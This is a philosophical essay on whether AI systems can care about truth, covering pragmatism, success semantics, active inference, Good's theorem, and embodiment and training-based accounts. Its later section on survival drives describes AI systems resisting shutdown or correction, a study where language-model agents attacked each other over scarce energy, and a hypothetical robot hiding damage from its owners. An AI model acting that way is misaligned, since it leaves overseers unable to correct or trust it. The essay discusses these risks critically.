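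Charles Sanders Peirce, in "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), described doubt as an irritation and inquiry as the struggle to end it. He thought of a belief as a habit that guides action, so someone who believes the ice will hold walks across the pond. People can also end a doubt by clinging to what they already think or by submitting to an authority, but such beliefs are hard to maintain around people who think differently. Peirce preferred the method of science because it lets beliefs depend on something "upon which our thinking has no effect". The following year, in "How to Make Our Ideas Clear", he explained truth as the opinion that all who investigate are fated to eventually agree on. Feedback is central to Peirce's account, but what the individual inquirer gains hardly matters.

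William James tied truth much more closely to the individual. In *Pragmatism* (1907) he called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". In one of his examples, a starving man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow-path. If he thinks of a house at the end of it and follows the path, he saves himself. The thought is true because the house is there and useful because he needs it, and James tended to treat these descriptions as equivalent. Bertrand Russell objected that by this standard Santa Claus exists, since believing in him works very well. James had a partial answer, because he wanted a belief to fit the whole of later experience, and belief in Santa Claus conflicts with what the child learns later. But this answer depends on the believer encountering contrary evidence, and people who hold some useful false beliefs never do.

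James also saw that hardly anyone tests most of what they believe. He wrote that truth lives mostly on credit. Beliefs pass from one person to another like banknotes, provided that somebody has checked them directly. This describes a language model rather well, since nearly everything it states relies on other people having checked. Sutton's remark that such a model mimics things that have a model of the world is in effect a complaint that it has never checked anything itself. But most people haven't checked what they know about Antarctica either, and they still know it. James's account requires checking somewhere in the system but leaves open who does it.

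In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), John Dewey argued that the philosophical tradition had gone wrong by comparing knowing to seeing. He called this the "spectator theory of knowledge", on which the knower looks at a finished reality and leaves it unchanged. Experimental science doesn't work that way, he argued, because experimenters change things on purpose and learn from the results. Astronomers can't move stars, but Dewey answered that they deliberately vary the conditions under which they observe, which serves the same logical purpose. This stretches the meaning of "acting" a long way, and a predictor that learns only from other people's star catalogues doesn't act even in that sense. Experiments on active and passive learning could help show whether it loses anything as a result.

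### Success semantics

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey connected truth with success more exactly. In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), he considers a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Ramsey suggests that this behaviour amounts to a belief that such caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. On this account, we can tell what a belief is about from the conditions under which acting on it is useful.

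J. T. Whyte turned this into a general theory in "Success Semantics" (1990). On his theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that actions based on it fulfil the desires that prompted them. If someone wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge, they go to the fridge. The presence of milk there guarantees that they get some, so it is the belief's truth condition.

The standard objection is that people often succeed when they act on false beliefs. Suppose Ana believes that the corner shop closes at six, when it closes at half past six. She hurries there at a quarter to six and gets her milk.

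Whyte's definition already answers this objection, because the condition it picks out must guarantee success whatever desire the belief is combined with. Ana's mistake does no harm while she wants milk. But if she wants to catch the shopkeeper as he locks up, she will stand outside at six and nobody will come. Only the shop's closing at six would guarantee her success in both cases and with any other desire. So one lucky success doesn't make her belief true, and neither does a long run of successes in satisfying the same desire.

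The reply works, but only for an agent with many different desires, because their variety fixes what the agent believes. One or two desires are not enough to settle it. If all Ramsey's chicken ever does about caterpillars is avoid them, there may be no fact of the matter about whether it believes that they are poisonous, that they taste foul, or just that they are not food. The same would be true of a program that learned from a single narrow reward. On this theory, goals help to give a system a standard of truth only if it has many of them and uses the same beliefs in pursuing them all.

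Robert Brandom raised a different difficulty in "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994). Actions depend on many beliefs and can fail because of obstacles nobody thought about. Ana can be right about closing time and still go without milk because she has the wrong street or the shop has sold out. One true belief guarantees success only if everything else she relies on is also true, so it is hard to define truth for any one belief without already using the notion of truth for the rest. Defenders can define the truth conditions of all her beliefs together, but this makes the theory much less simple.

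Even if the theory correctly explains what makes an agent's beliefs true, it does not show that only agents have states that can be true. That would follow only if no other account of truth conditions worked, and some philosophers try to base another account on a system's training.

### Active inference

In neuroscience, Karl Friston and others have developed active inference, a mathematical theory of creatures that act in order to test their beliefs. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the difference between brains and generative AI. Both contain generative models, which predict what will be observed. A brain's model has to predict and control what the creature will sense as a result of its own actions, which lets the creature intervene in the world and constantly test its best model. Pezzulo and colleagues, who include Friston, regard this testing as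 essential to genuine understanding and call the models of generative AI passive by comparison. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025), a later article, discusses AI systems that would learn by predicting, interacting with and changing their surroundings.

An active inference agent compares plans by their expected free energy and picks the plan with the lowest. For a plan π, this is

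*G*(π) = −E[ln *p*(*o* | *C*)] − E[*D*(*q*(*s* | *o*, π) ‖ *q*(*s* | π))].

The symbols have these meanings:

- *o* is an outcome the agent may observe, such as a wet coat, and *s* is the hidden state of the world behind it, such as an approaching storm.
- *q* stands for the agent's own probabilities. *q*(*s* | π) is what it believes about the state before carrying out the plan, and *q*(*s* | *o*, π) is what it will believe after observing *o*.
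- *C* stands for the agent's preferences, and *p*(*o* | *C*) expresses them as if they were probabilities. The more the agent wants an outcome, the higher the number.
- E is the average over the outcomes the agent expects from the plan.
- *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it measures how much an observation would change the agent's mind.

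The first, practical term is low when the plan will probably lead to outcomes the agent wants. The second term, the expected information gain, is subtracted, so a plan scores better the more the agent expects to learn from it.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, and one plan includes walking to a window where it can see for certain whether rain is coming. If it sees rain, its probability moves from 0.3 to 1, a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or 1.20. If it sees a clear sky, the divergence is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36. The average is 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.61. Suppose also that the agent's preferences give 0.9 to staying dry and 0.1 to getting wet. Getting wet is then worse than staying dry by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Dividing 0.61 by 2.2 gives 0.28, so the agent will go to the window even if this raises its chance of getting wet by up to 28 percentage points. The formula measures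 knowledge and comfort on the same scale, so whoever writes down the preferences determines how much comfort the agent will risk for knowledge.

An agent that cared only about avoiding surprise might have no reason to learn, since it could sit in a dark, silent room where its predictions would always come true. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered this objection in 2012 by pointing out that animals expect to be fed and warm, so a dark room would soon surprise them. That explains why a hungry animal leaves the room, but not why a comfortable one explores. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) showed mathematically that the most natural way of extending free energy to future events discourages exploration. The term that rewards gaining information does not follow from minimising prediction error, so theorists have to justify it separately. Active inference is therefore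 a good description of an agent that wants to know things, but it does not prove that every agent must want to.

The formula also counts against the view that truth needs practical goals. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proves that if the agent likes all outcomes equally and any costs are counted separately, the practical term is the same for every plan and only information gain is left. Such an agent still goes to the window, even though it does not care whether it gets wet. Its only goal is to find out, but it is still an agent because it chooses actions for what they will reveal, so the result does not undermine the claim that truth needs agency.

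The formula also doesn't need an organism. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) uses it to steer a system built from language models. *Predictive Minds* (2023) treats language models themselves as unusual active inference agents. They already have a generative model but mainly lack a tight loop between their actions and what they then perceive. Connecting a language model to a browser or a programming environment supplies part of that loop.

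### Good's theorem and the umbrella

If value is measured by information gain, learning is valuable by definition. The statistician I. J. Good asked whether an agent that cares only about practical results would also have a reason to learn. His paper "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) proves that it would, provided the evidence is free. Ramsey had found the same result decades earlier in a note he did not publish.

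Let *U*(*a*, *s*) be the value of doing *a* when the world is in state *s*. An agent that decides now can expect

max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*).

An agent that first looks at some evidence *e* can choose a different action for each result, so it can expect

Σ *P*(*e*) × [max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s* | *e*) *U*(*a*, *s*)].

The second figure is never lower than the first, because the agent that looks can always do what it would have done without looking. It is higher if at least one possible result would make a different action better.

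Suppose someone is leaving home and the chance of rain is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet causes 10. Without a forecast, leaving the umbrella behind causes an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, so it is better to carry it. With a perfect forecast, the person carries it only on rainy days, which reduces the average annoyance from 1 unit to 0.3. The forecast is worth the difference, 0.7 units.

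If getting wet means a loss of only 1, the forecast has no value. Without it, the person leaves the umbrella at home and expects to lose 0.3. When rain is forecast, they lose 1 whether they carry the umbrella or get wet.

| Cost of getting wet | Best choice without a forecast | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with a perfect forecast | Value of the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
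| 1 | leave the umbrella | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | leave the umbrella | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | carry it | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 100 | carry it | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The last row shows that higher stakes don't always give an agent more reason to find out the truth. When getting wet is ten times worse, knowing the weather is worth no more than before, because the person would have carried the umbrella anyway. The forecast can only save them the trouble of carrying it on dry days.

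Accuracy is also worth less than one might expect. If the cost of getting wet is 10, as before, and the forecast is right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not rain is coming, a dry forecast lowers the chance of rain from 30 per cent to 12.5. The expected cost of going without the umbrella is then 1.25, which is still more than the cost of 1 for carrying it, so the person carries it whatever the forecast and gains nothing from checking. At 80 per cent accuracy, going without the umbrella after a dry forecast has a slightly lower expected cost than carrying it, and checking is worth 0.02.

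An agent that maximised information gain would treat all these cases alike. It would value seeing if rain is coming at 0.61, whether getting wet was a disaster or didn't matter to it at all. Good's agent wants the truth only when a choice depends on it. The argument from goals can establish little more than that having goals gives a system a reason to want some truths. Those goals give it no reason to want other truths, or to care about being wrong about them.

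Good's theorem also holds only under certain conditions. Looking must take no money, time or effort, and it must not change the facts or how other people behave, so the theorem doesn't cover a negotiator who does better by visibly not knowing the other side's offer. The knowledge itself must do no harm, which excludes knowing what is in Friedman's fatal box. The agent must also maximise expected value. Lara Buchak showed in 2010 that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can rationally turn down free evidence.

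James thought people collect truths that make no difference to what they are doing because almost any fact may matter some day. A stock of these "extra truths", as he called them, is useful for situations that might arise. The point is sound, and a system with more varied work ahead of it should keep a larger stock. A chatbot that answers millions of people can use the closing times of shops it will never visit. But those facts are worth knowing because of choices its users make, and the users, not the chatbot, bear the consequences if a closing time is wrong.

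## The argument that caring about truth needs a body with something at stake

Some writers think that a chatbot cannot care whether it is right, because its mistakes do it no harm. In their view, it could care only if it had a body of its own to look after.

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the editor Sean Coyne make this argument in their book series *Mentoring the Machines*. Vervaeke also went through it in two recorded conversations, Climbing Mount Sophia's *Wisdom in the Age of AI* and Into the Impossible's *Mentoring the Machines*. It has five steps and a conclusion:

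1. An intelligent creature has to ignore nearly everything it could notice, remember or do. It is therefore always liable to ignore something that matters, and so to deceive itself.
2. Rationality is the capacity to catch and correct this self-deception. A system can be highly intelligent without it.
3. A system will correct itself in this way only if it cares about the truth.
4. Only a system that takes care of itself can care about anything.
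5. Only an autopoietic, or self-making, system has real needs and so takes care of itself.
6. Therefore only a self-making system can be rational or care about the truth.

Vervaeke illustrates the later steps with a fire and a paramecium. Both organise themselves, but only the paramecium, a single-celled organism, seeks what it needs to survive. It swims towards food and away from poison, and Vervaeke sees a very rudimentary form of pleasure in this. People have since put the capacity to care to new uses, much as they use the tongue for speech, which it did not originally evolve for. Biologists call such a change of use exaptation.

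Vervaeke leaves open the possibility that a machine could care. He says an artificial mind would not need neurons or a human evolutionary history, but it would have to be alive in some sense. It would also need company, because he thinks norms of self-correction arise only among beings who recognise one another. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), which he co-wrote, goes further by arguing that agency and cognition are not fundamentally computational. The blog New Savanna, in notes on Vervaeke's 2023 video essay about AI, complains that "autopoiesis" tends to stand in for things nobody understands.

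Step 3 can be doubted even without considering bodies. As Patel pointed out, language models can already abandon a failing approach partway through a problem. Vervaeke could reply that this is not genuine self-correction, since nothing is at stake for the model. But then he would be claiming only that correcting errors doesn't make an uncaring system rational, and no longer that such systems leave their errors uncorrected. His position has moved away from claims about what the models can do. In the conversation on Climbing Mount Sophia, he denied that they had general intelligence, because they could do very well on a law exam and still fail to write a good school philosophy essay. According to the description of a 2025 lecture by Vervaeke, in *What AI Can Never Be*, they have forms of generalised intelligence but still lack bodies and don't care about anything.

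Paolo and colleagues apply Vervaeke and Coyne's argument to engineering. They attribute two faults of language models, making things up and being hard to align with human values, to the same lack of care about truth. They argue that better prompts and human feedback don't address this underlying problem. They want agents that give priority to their own continued existence and to their ties with people, "thereby learning the value of truth". Most of what the argument has to prove is that these priorities would teach an agent to value truth. The paper also cites a 1963 experiment in which a kitten that moved itself developed normal vision while one that was only carried along did not, but that is evidence about learning to see, not about caring.

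### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote similarly in his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language" that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. In one of his examples, a friend kept a white rat that followed her around campus. A dog frightened the rat, which ran up the leg of her jeans, and she had to take them down in public to get it out. A reader has to know what embarrassment is like to see why the story is funny. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, explains that even someone translating such a story into German needs to grasp the embarrassment. For Haugeland, a computer cannot fully understand because it has no sense of self for events to enlarge or diminish.

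Chatbots now translate stories like this well and can explain the joke, so Haugeland was wrong if he meant that only something capable of embarrassment could do this. He may still be right that doing this is not the same as understanding the story.

Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk on the same theme, distinguishes two kinds of intelligence: reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, and judgment, which is dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Suppose a hospital record describes a patient as 89 years old and pregnant. A program that only reckons may pass both entries along, since each is in the right format. A nurse knows that one must be wrong, because she is concerned with the patient and uses the record only as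 a guide.

A modern program could flag that record too, so the example illustrates the distinction better than it proves that machines fall short. More importantly for the body claim, Smith describes a commitment to the world, not to oneself. A scientist who gives up the theory that made her career because new results contradict it has this kind of commitment, and she acts on it against her own interests. Smith and Haugeland therefore offer support for the idea that caring about truth is more than producing true answers, but very little for the idea that it grows out of looking after oneself.

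In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023) objects that Smith's conception of judgment is highly idealized and sets too high a standard for practical purposes. She argues that it may be the right standard for intelligence, but it does not clearly show when to use AI. Many people also fall short of it in their everyday work.

### Risking something by speaking

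Kim and Jo, in *AI is incapable of telling the truth*, make a stronger claim than any of these writers. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Michel Foucault, they argue that people speak truthfully because their mortal existence is at stake in what they say. They say an AI system risks nothing because it has no body, anxiety or conscience. It recombines the internet's "idle talk", Heidegger's term for repeating what people say without making it one's own. From Foucault they take the idea that truth takes shape as speakers care for themselves. For example, a doctor can give a standard definition of pain, but a patient may not accept it as the truth about the pain she feels.

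The pain example works because the patient is talking about herself. If a chatbot says that the last train leaves at 23.40, and it does, the statement is true, and its truth doesn't depend on anyone being mortal. Kim and Jo describe something closer to sincerity, or to revealing oneself, than to truth.

Foucault drew a similar line in lectures at Berkeley in 1983, where he discussed *parrhesia*, the ancient Greek practice of speaking frankly at some danger to oneself. A philosopher who tells a tyrant that his rule is unjust practises *parrhesia*. A grammar teacher does not, even though he believes the truths he teaches, because he runs no risk. For Foucault, risk is the mark of one kind of truth-telling, and the speaker's courage is evidence of sincerity, which a chatbot cannot offer. But the risk that makes the philosopher credible also keeps most of the tyrant's subjects from speaking.

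### A network that depends on its own answers

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to give a neural network something to lose. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist, traces feelings to homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps internal states such as temperature within survivable limits. The researchers compare their network to someone who must learn to tell coffee from beer while occasionally needing to drink one or the other to stay at the right level of alertness.

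The network's task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. It was small even for its time, with two hidden layers of 80 and 60 units. Unusually, the digits affected the network reading them. Digits from 5 to 9 raised its learning rate, which sets how far each example shifts the weights, and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. At intervals (every hundred images in the paper's example), the network could "ingest" the current digit or not. It first simulated two versions of itself on recent images, one with the altered learning rate and one with the current rate, and it ingested the digit if the altered version got more of the images right.

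The researchers then repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that every picture of a zero might now count as a nine. They compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted at random, running each 20 times. When no labels changed, the constant-rate network was the most accurate, and the homeostatic network stayed only slightly behind it up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps, or one every hundred images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, which is 10 per cent for ten digits, while the homeostatic network's went on improving. Images of clothing gave similar results.

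Man and colleagues say that the network has its own "skin in the game", because if it misidentifies a digit it may wrongly predict what the digit will do to it. But the pseudocode in the paper does not include this risk. The program calculates the altered learning rate from the network's guess, without using the digit's true label, and if the network ingests the digit, the program sets the rate to exactly the value the network has just tested. A network that mistakes a 7 for a 2 will test a lower rate and, if that works better, get that lower rate, so misreading the 7 does it no harm.

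The guess therefore only determines whether the network tries a higher or a lower rate next. The benefit comes from testing a small change on recent data and keeping it if it helps, and a programmer could do the same by tossing a coin to choose the direction. The researchers also did not compare their network with Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically. The experiment shows that an adjustable learning rate beats a fixed one when the rules change very fast, but not that the network learned better because it had something at stake.

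### From mortality to care

A more ambitious proposal comes from a group that includes Damasio. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, set two minimal conditions for physical embodiment and name them after ideas of Heidegger's:

- Being-in-the-world: the agent is part of its environment, so events there can alter its sensors, its limbs or the way it makes decisions.
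- Being-towards-death: there are terminal states, from which no action leads anywhere else, and the agent drifts towards them unless it spends energy to stay away.

An agent in this position has a reason to keep its options open. The paper measures options by empowerment, a quantity that researchers in artificial life introduced in 2005. In its simplest form it is

*E* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′),

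where *A* is the agent's action, *S*′ is the state that follows, *p*(*a*) is the probability with which the agent picks each action, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much the action reveals about the outcome. An agent at a junction that can reliably reach any of four different places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If it can reach only two, it has 1 bit. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so its empowerment is zero, and an agent that tries to keep its empowerment high will also tend to stay alive.

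Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that care for others can come from the same source. Other agents affect what an agent can do later, so over a long enough period their welfare starts to matter to it. Helping others survive may also let a mortal agent extend its striving beyond its own death. The paper offers definitions and a research plan but no simulations of its own, and relies on other people's experiments for support.

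The most relevant of these is in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024). Yoshida and Man modelled it on studies of capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. Two simulated agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. At each step, a high level has a 0.1 probability of falling to low, and the run ends in failure if either agent stays low for ten steps. Only one agent, the possessor, has food, which it can eat or pass to its partner. The possessor earns reward by reducing its drive, a number that measures how far it is from its ideal state.

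Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the possessor. One looked after only itself. Another also did so but could see its partner's energy level. In the other two, the partner's need was part of the possessor's own drive:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner).

Only one of these two could see the partner's energy. The possessors that cared only for themselves rarely passed food, whether or not they could see that their partner was starving. Both coupled versions kept the partner fed, and the one that could also see the partner's energy passed food mainly when the partner needed it. Tests in two larger simulated environments showed the same pattern.

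Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found much the same with a different kind of agent. In a one-step version of the problem, the agent switched from eating to passing only when the coupling strength reached about 0.91. Seeing the partner's state without coupling changed nothing, and even coupled agents did not reliably rescue their partner when staying alive used more energy.

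Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's result as support, because care appeared once the self had expanded to include another. But Yoshida and Man made that expansion themselves, by writing the partner into the possessor's drive and choosing a weight of 0.5. Without that change, the need to survive produced no care for the partner.

The result also bears on caring about truth, because looking after itself did not make the possessor that could see its partner care about a fact that did not affect it. It had accurate information about the partner's hunger but did not use it, because its own drive did not depend on that hunger.

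### Which truths a survivor needs

A creature that has to survive has reason to care about some truths. A paramecium must tell food from poison, but it doesn't need to know how old the pond is. Good's theorem implies that agents with goals in general also have reason to care about some truths but not others. An agent that seeks empowerment, meaning many options, has reason to care about more of them, because it needs to know what its actions would do in many situations. But this only gives it reason to learn about things it can influence, which don't include a galaxy that exploded long ago.

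An error can even help a system survive. Imagine two delivery robots that must reach their chargers before their batteries run out. One has an accurate gauge, and the other's gauge reads ten points too low. If both turn back when the gauge shows 15 per cent, the second robot gets stranded less often. An accurate gauge with a more cautious rule would work just as well, but the need to survive gives a robot no reason to prefer the accurate gauge to the faulty one.

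Vervaeke would answer that this is exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one use takes on another. Caring began with food and poison, and people extended it to truth, goodness and beauty. This may well be how humans came to care about galaxies. But a trait can keep its new use after losing the old one. A person at risk of Huntington's disease, which doctors cannot cure, may take the genetic test simply because they would rather know. Their wish to know does not depend on any benefit to their survival, even if it grew out of wishes that did.

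The exaptation story explains one way that caring about truth could begin, but the body claim requires it to be the only way. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of their descendants flew, but engineers built aircraft without repeating that step. Vervaeke's best evidence that caring about truth, unlike flight, can begin in only one way is that everything known to care about truth is alive. That deserves some weight, but all those creatures share a common ancestor, so they are closer to one independent case than to millions.

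A designer might also give a system a direct stake in accuracy. Man and colleagues' network came close to this, because it measured its own condition by how many recent images it could classify correctly. If a system could have a stake in being right without first having a stake in staying alive, the argument would no longer require a living body.

### The router and the recommender

Paolo and colleagues define embodiment much more loosely than Vervaeke does. They count anything that perceives its surroundings, acts on them, learns from them and adapts as embodied, even if those surroundings are digital, so their network router qualifies. They also expect that "personal assistant" language models would be embodied in a world of symbols once they can keep learning from the people they work for.

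Under this definition, the project doesn't have to build artificial life, but it loses the stake that was supposed to explain caring. When a router sends packets the wrong way, the customers are harmed but the router isn't, and an engineer repairs or replaces it. If a router is embodied enough to learn the value of truth, then the body claim requires only an agent that keeps learning from the results of its actions. Sutton asks for the same thing without requiring a body.

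Paolo and colleagues' other example raises more problems for them. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models are. A recommender has a clear objective, to hold people's attention, and the platform's business depends on it, so Paolo and colleagues say the goal is tied to the system's own survival. The system learns almost entirely by interacting with users. It even experiments on them by showing a user something to find out whether they like it.

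A recommender therefore has, at least loosely, both of the things that Paolo and colleagues want agents to put first: its own continued existence and its ties to people. By their reasoning, it should be learning the value of truth. Instead, it learns what people will keep watching, and Paolo and colleagues themselves warn that such systems can promote addictive behaviour and harmful content. A recommender may discover many truths about its users' tastes, but whether the posts it shows them are true doesn't affect it unless users start to leave over false ones.

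The strict definition avoids this objection because neither a router nor a recommender makes its own parts, but it also excludes every robot on sale. It is hard for a defender of the body claim to maintain both that bodies and needs are linked and that engineers could feasibly build such agents.

### Whose stake is it?

There are intermediate cases. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to make a simulated agent vulnerable, such as having its vision get worse as its energy runs down or letting damage scramble its memory. A program could also rent its own servers with the money it earns, and the hosting company would delete it if the money ran out. Its sensors and decision rules would depend on its surroundings, and it would drift towards a terminal state unless it worked. Such a program seems to meet both of the researchers' conditions without having a body in any ordinary sense.

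The program's stake may not really be its own, since somebody arranged it. Man and colleagues raise this complaint against earlier research, in which programmers told a system to keep certain numbers within a range and called them homeostatic, even though the system's ability to work didn't necessarily depend on them. Their remedy is to make failure impair the system itself, so that a badly regulated network becomes worse at regulating itself. This makes the network more like a starving animal, which finds it harder to hunt, than a thermostat, which works just as well in a cold house.

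It seems less important that someone designed the arrangement. Natural selection gave animals hunger, and nobody concludes that an animal's hunger belongs to natural selection. It also doesn't help to say that a programmer could change the program's goals from outside, since drugs can change a person's appetite or mood.

Copies are a more serious problem. If the developers back up the program every night, deleting it erases at most a day's memories. In most reinforcement learning, as Christov-Moore and colleagues point out, reaching a terminal state resets the agent and its environment for another attempt. A program would be truly mortal only if its owners refused to keep a copy, and few companies would want to do that with an expensive system. It is also odd to suppose that a program could lose the ability to care about truth because someone had made a backup.

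A defender of the body claim might say that the stake has to be felt. Damasio holds that in creatures with minds, feelings are the mental expression of how well the body is doing. If caring requires feelings of this kind, a program's account balance is not enough, however much depends on it. But this turns the body claim into a theory of consciousness, which we cannot settle by watching whether a system corrects its mistakes.

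### A machine that wants to stay on

Many AI safety researchers regard a drive to survive as one of the most dangerous things a powerful machine could have. They usually worry that it may arise without anyone intending it. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal afterwards, and a reason to gain control over its surroundings, because control helps with most goals. The body claim implies that designers should build this drive in on purpose. Christov-Moore and colleagues even call the pursuit of empowerment a "will-to-power", after Nietzsche.

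The proponents know about the problem. Man and colleagues ask what could possibly go wrong with robots optimised for self-preservation, and Vervaeke says giving these machines robotic bodies would make the alignment problem orders of magnitude worse. They have offered several replies.

One is to add empathy. Man and colleagues point to an earlier proposal by Man and Damasio that machines with feelings about themselves should also have feelings that let them understand the self-interest of others. Yoshida and Man's experiment shows that this can work in a very small world, if the designers can specify whose needs count and how much. In Sanyal's simulations, empathy became less dependable under pressure, when it would matter most.

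Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent that learns to value its options will avoid drastic actions that cannot be undone. They admit that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They also think shared vulnerability may make an agent easier to correct. But the caution they describe would also give the agent a reason to stop an engineer from switching it off, because permanent shutdown is the most irreversible event from the agent's point of view.

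Paolo and colleagues argue that adjusting an agent's goals is more straightforward than editing vast amounts of training data, and that people already know how to guide embodied minds from raising children and training pets. They accept that such agents would still need oversight. Raising a child is different, however, because parents can rely on instincts that children share with them, and a small child cannot do much damage.

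*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested how language models behave when given a need to survive, by putting pairs of agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. The averages and spreads match six trials per condition, so these figures probably represent five attacks in six trials and one in six. GPT-4.1 never attacked, and Claude models tended to share. These models are now old, and their "need" was a description in a prompt. But the same need led to violence in one model and not in others, so what they had learned in training seems to have mattered more than the stake.

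A drive to survive also threatens honesty. Suppose a maintenance robot has damaged a pump, and its owners scrap robots that damage pumps. If the robot wants to survive, it has a strong reason to find out exactly what happened and an equally strong reason not to tell its owners. It would then be like Frankfurt's liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it.

Vervaeke proposes making machines care as much as possible about what is true, good and beautiful, instead of aligning them with people. They would then find that reality was far more complex than they could master, however powerful they became, and he hopes this would make them humble. A robot like that might own up about the pump, but only if it cared more about the truth than about being scrapped. The story of the paramecium doesn't explain how a creature that began by looking after itself would come to put the truth ahead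 of its own survival.

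## The view that training alone can give a model a standard of truth

Several philosophers think that training alone can supply a standard of truth. They argue that if training keeps the inner states that help a model get things right and alters the ones that don't, then getting things right becomes the function of those states, as pumping blood is the function of a heart. A false state would then be defective even if it never harmed the model, so the model would need neither a body nor goals in the world to get something wrong.

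### What a text predictor's words answer to

Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a bare text predictor has no standard of truth. He compares three prompts: "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which calls for "Neil Armstrong"; "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", which calls for "the Shire"; and "Twinkle twinkle", which calls for "little star". The first answer is a fact about the world, the second is a fact about a novel, and the third completes a line of a nursery rhyme. The predictor handles all three the same way, by finding the words most likely to come next. Shanahan writes that it has "no access to any external reality against which its words might be measured".

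Shanahan accepts that a language model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. He doubts that training on human ratings changes much, because the model still predicts likely words, but ones that raters would also approve of. He would be more willing to talk about belief if the model were part of a larger system that formed hypotheses about a picture, checked them, and retrained the model not to repeat the false ones.

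He conflates being able to check an answer with having an answer that can be wrong. Neither a barometer nor a printed sentence can check itself against the world, but both can be wrong. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that declarative sentences have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, and that this function comes from the conventions of a language. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applies her account to language models. On that account, a chatbot's sentence can be false regardless of what happened inside the chatbot. But the barometer's standard comes from its makers, and the sentence's comes from English speakers. It is harder to say whether anything inside the model has a standard of its own.

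### Beliefs, daydreams and selection

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's inner states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Like Velleman, they distinguish belief by its tie to truth. On their view, a false belief is defective even if it is useful, but a false daydream is not.

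They argue that, for a model trained only on text, the standard is instead whether an inner state helps to predict the next token. This holds even if the model has built a detailed picture of the world. If a false but simpler picture predicted the text better, it would be the successful one.

Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways in which a model could acquire truth as a standard. Developers can reward it for truthful answers after the initial training. They can connect it to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of the camera. Or they can train it on text chosen because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, because the argument depends on what the model's states are supposed to do.

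This view rests on a theory of functions that Millikan worked out in the 1980s. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because hearts still exist as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. A major theme of *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) is that theories of function that ignore history have trouble with things that can't do their job. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping because of its history.

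The same idea can explain how a signal can be true or false. *Teleosemantics* (2016) uses the example of monkeys' alarm calls, and explains a call's meaning by how the animals that hear it respond, rather than by what happens in the one that makes it. If a call sends the hearers into the bushes, and hiding there helps only when an eagle is overhead, then the call means that an eagle is overhead, and it is false when there isn't one.

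Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is near enough to natural selection for the theory to apply. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower error, but both processes keep what works. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from further functions it serves by doing so. They argue that when raters follow guidelines that call for truthful answers, the model acquires the further function of stating facts. It can have this function without performing it well, just as prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, and those reactions are still mistakes about predators.

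They also deny that a body would settle the matter. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its data would be as rich as human experience, but its immediate task would still be to continue a sequence. A model trained only on text, meanwhile, can refer to things through the people who wrote about them, just as most people rely on others to refer to enriched uranium.

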